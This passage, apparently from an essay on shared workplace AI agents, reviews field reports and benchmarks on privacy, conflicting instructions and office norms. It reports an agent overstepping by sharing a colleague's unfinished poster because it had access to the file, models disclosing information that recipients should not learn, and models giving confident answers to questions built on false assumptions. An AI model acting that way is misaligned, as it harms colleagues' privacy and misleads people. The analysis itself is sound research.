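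The questions tested several skills, so these scores are not rates of error about old notes, but one of the weaknesses is closely related. Some questions made a false assumption, such as that a problem had been with one service when it had been with another. OpenAI's models tended to answer confidently and add only at the end that the answer concerned something else. GPT-6 Astra did this on 25 per cent of the questions that an agent should have declined to answer, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 8 per cent. A colleague who read only the first line would be misinformed, even though the agent had found the right messages.

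### Failures where people's claims conflict

A participant working on a poster kept the unfinished file in the team's folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the participant said it looked good and they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted a link to the file.

The colleague who asked presumably wanted to see the poster, so an assistant that served only the colleague would have done well by sharing it. But the participant wanted to wait. Most offices already have a norm that people decide for themselves when to show unfinished work. The remark about not being able to wait also implied that the poster was yet to be shown. The agent had permission to open the file and treated that as permission to share it.

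*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested similar judgements in 125 simulated office tasks. In each task, an agent wrote a message using records that typically held four things the recipient needed and four the recipient should not learn. Depending on the model, 16 to 51 per cent of messages disclosed at least one thing the recipient should not learn. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the least, but it also left out almost half of what recipients needed. GPT-5 included 93 per cent of what recipients needed, but disclosed something it shouldn't have in 28 per cent of cases. All the models tested are old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

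Every item in a test like this has a correct label, but people who worked with Team Agent were less sure how to label information in practice. One said that even the engineers sometimes could not tell what they should share broadly and what should stay within the team.

The wall around private conversations avoided that judgement, but it also stopped Team Agent from using private information at all. One participant explained that a human program manager often hears things in private that affect how they run a project, without repeating them to the group. A softer rule might let the agent use private information as long as it disclosed nothing, but using a secret can also reveal it. If an engineer tells the agent privately that she is about to resign, and it stops suggesting her for long projects, her colleagues may soon guess why.

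People had the opposite worry about the agent's memory, which several chat spaces shared. One person did not want the agent to repeat to 1,500 people what it had learned in a group of 20. Another used a chat for team leads only and wanted the agent to know what they discussed there but to be discreet about it. Nobody was confident that it would be discreet, so people moved conversations about hiring to places the agent could not access. Staff in the London Underground control room had made their work easier to overhear so that colleagues could help. Some teams using the agent instead hid part of their work from it, which protected their secrets but left it with a less accurate picture of what they did.

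Conflict can also be about the agent itself. Describing the arrangement in general, one participant compared the agent to an intern with "nine people on the team telling them what they should be doing". The same participant recalled asking the agent to respond less often. It agreed, but the participant had no idea where in its memory it had recorded the request. One person may have changed the agent's behavior for all nine or, if the change didn't apply to the whole team, the next person's request might undo it.

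The agent could not work out whom to obey by learning more about the nine people, unless they had already decided. They might let a team lead decide, or let each person control only the agent's private messages to them. Each case in Muses-Bench starts with a ranking of this sort, but here somebody still had to make one.

### Failures where no norm exists yet

Team Agent's coaching function caused some of the sharpest disagreements. An engineering lead told the agent in front of the team to "stop talking". It replied in a private message that, as a team member, it would have preferred to hear this in private. The lead was impressed and showed the message to everyone. In another team, the agent privately objected to the mood of a sarcastic joke, and a participant was "freaked" out.

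A better joke detector would have prevented the second message but not the disagreement behind it. One participant thought giving such feedback was a manager's job and should never be an agent's. Another, a manager, could imagine welcoming it from an agent when no human colleague dared to speak up. Office customs about who may criticise whom depend on seniority and friendship, which a program doesn't have. Participants were also divided about the agent's praise. Some found it insincere, while one trusted the agent more because it was sociable.

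In many teams, an emoji reaction to a message means that somebody has seen the problem and may be dealing with it. When Team Agent reacted to a request for help, people assumed that someone was handling it and kept quiet, which one participant called a "bystander effect". The custom works only if everybody who reacts can help, a condition no team had needed to state before.

Several people felt that the agent was watching them. One suspected that their team was using its chat less as a result, though nobody measured this. The feeling of being watched is plausible, since Li and colleagues include questions that require an agent to identify, from a long record of messages, a colleague who leaves the work to others. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, answered 83 per cent of the questions in that category correctly. A firm could therefore have an agent that is fairly good at identifying such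 colleagues before it has decided who may ask the agent to do so.

Participants agreed more on how an agent should gain freedom. One said that a team gives a junior employee easy tasks first, and harder ones once they do those well. One team treated Team Agent as a new hire and confined it to low-stakes work in its own chat. Anthropic, by contrast, reports that the teams that get the most out of Claude Tag give it "generous access from the start", although it also advises starting with a few channels. Gradual freedom and generous access are compatible if access and initiative are separate, since an agent could read everything in a folder and still say nothing until somebody asks. How an agent should earn more initiative is less clear. People tend to judge a colleague's competence as a whole, but one participant found that Team Agent was excellent at debugging and still got "all the social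 norms wrong". A good debugging record is therefore poor evidence that it will know when to keep quiet.

### What a better model of one user could prevent

Suppose the developers improved the agent only in its understanding of individual people, so that it predicted each one's wishes much more accurately. That would help with some of these failures:

| Failure | Kind | Would a better model of one user prevent it? |
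|---|---|---|
| Citing old notes as current | Information | No, because it depends on the status of the document |
| Tagging the vice-president | Information | Probably, if the model was of the vice-president |
| Sharing the poster | Conflict | Yes, if the model was of the poster's author and not of the colleague who asked |
| Ignoring useful private conversations | Conflict | No, because the difficulty is what others may find out |
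| Taking orders from nine people | Conflict | No, because someone has to decide who is in charge |
| Praising people who dislike it | No norm | Yes in private messages, but less so in a shared chat |
| Criticising people's tone | No norm | Partly, since it could spare those who object, but not settle whether it has the right |
| Reacting to calls for help | No norm | No, because the reaction misleads everybody who sees it |

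In the cases of the vice-president and the poster, the agent needed to understand a person who had not asked it for anything. Good models of every individual would help a lot, but the agent would also need to know whose wishes counted at that moment. Lamb and Kling's idea of the social actor adds something close to this to a profile of a single user.

Sharing an agent caused only some of these problems, though a defender of one-user assistants might blame it for all of them. If every employee had a private assistant, nobody would have to decide which of nine people it obeyed. The technical lead's own assistant could also have found the lost design document, which was the best success story. I think this is a good argument for giving many tasks to personal assistants, and Claude Tag's private conversations work much like that. But a personal assistant that could open the team's folder could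 just as easily have shared the poster, tagged the vice-president, or filled a document with mistaken comments. These failures came from acting in a space that other people used, which an assistant can also do on behalf of one person.

### Assistant, arbiter and manager

Participants disagreed about whether Team Agent was a tool, an intern or a colleague. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, classify workplace AI by who makes a decision and who has to answer for it. They interviewed 16 workers in the United States who used AI systems every day: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management, a group that includes both managers and the people whose work such systems direct. They found three roles:

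| Role of the AI system | Who decides | What the worker has to answer for | What the worker needs an explanation for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The worker | Their own decision | Checking the system's advice against their own reasoning |
| Arbiter | The system | The system's decision, to a customer | Telling the customer why, and what to do next |
| Manager | The system, by default | Any departure from its output | Challenging how it distributes work over time |

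The healthcare workers mostly had AI assistants. One wanted warnings from a program that looks for bleeding in medical scans when its results might be unreliable, for instance because of the thickness of the image slices. Experts wanted a brief signal they could check quickly, while trainees needed the full reasoning to learn from. The existing systems gave everyone the same explanation. A better model of one user would help most here, although it would have to keep up as a trainee becomes an expert.

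In finance, a system approved or refused applications and an employee told the customer. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one employee said. Another had seen the system approve one of two friends in very similar situations and refuse the other, and could only apologize. Some workers knew that a bankruptcy had followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance, but had little means of giving the system this information. Lee and colleagues call this an asymmetry between accountability and authority, because the employee answers for a decision that somebody or something else made. An explanation that suited the employee might not help the customer, who needs to know what to change before applying again.

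The third group worked with systems that scheduled shifts, allocated resources or recommended decisions. A worker at a multinational chain described three people on the same early shift, one of whom the system "always, always" put at the bar. The worker suspected that it favoured whoever was faster but had no way to find out. Explaining one day's assignment would not settle this, because the complaint is about a pattern over many days and involves the other two people. The worker also missed talking to managers and colleagues, which was how people used to learn the job and negotiate exceptions. A participant who saw the system from the manager's side complained that people who ignored it broke "everything for everyone else". Both participants may have been right, because each saw a part of the work that the other didn't.

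Two of the five systems in this group only made recommendations. Lee and colleagues still count them as managers because the organisations expected staff to follow the recommendations or justify not doing so. The same program could therefore be an assistant in one firm and a manager in another. Team Agent had a little of this power when it interrupted a lively chat debate to suggest a meeting. One participant pointed out that people then had to turn down a meeting with a colleague, even though neither person had wanted one.

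The study is small, and its evidence is older than its date suggests. *The AI-DEC* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2024) reported results from another part of the same sessions, so the interviews took place by mid-2024, before products such as Claude Tag existed. Each role also corresponds largely to one industry. Finance workers might need explanations for customers because of the role their system plays, or because finance has many disappointed customers. To separate the effects of role and industry, researchers could follow one program in two similar firms, only one of which requires staff to justify ignoring it.
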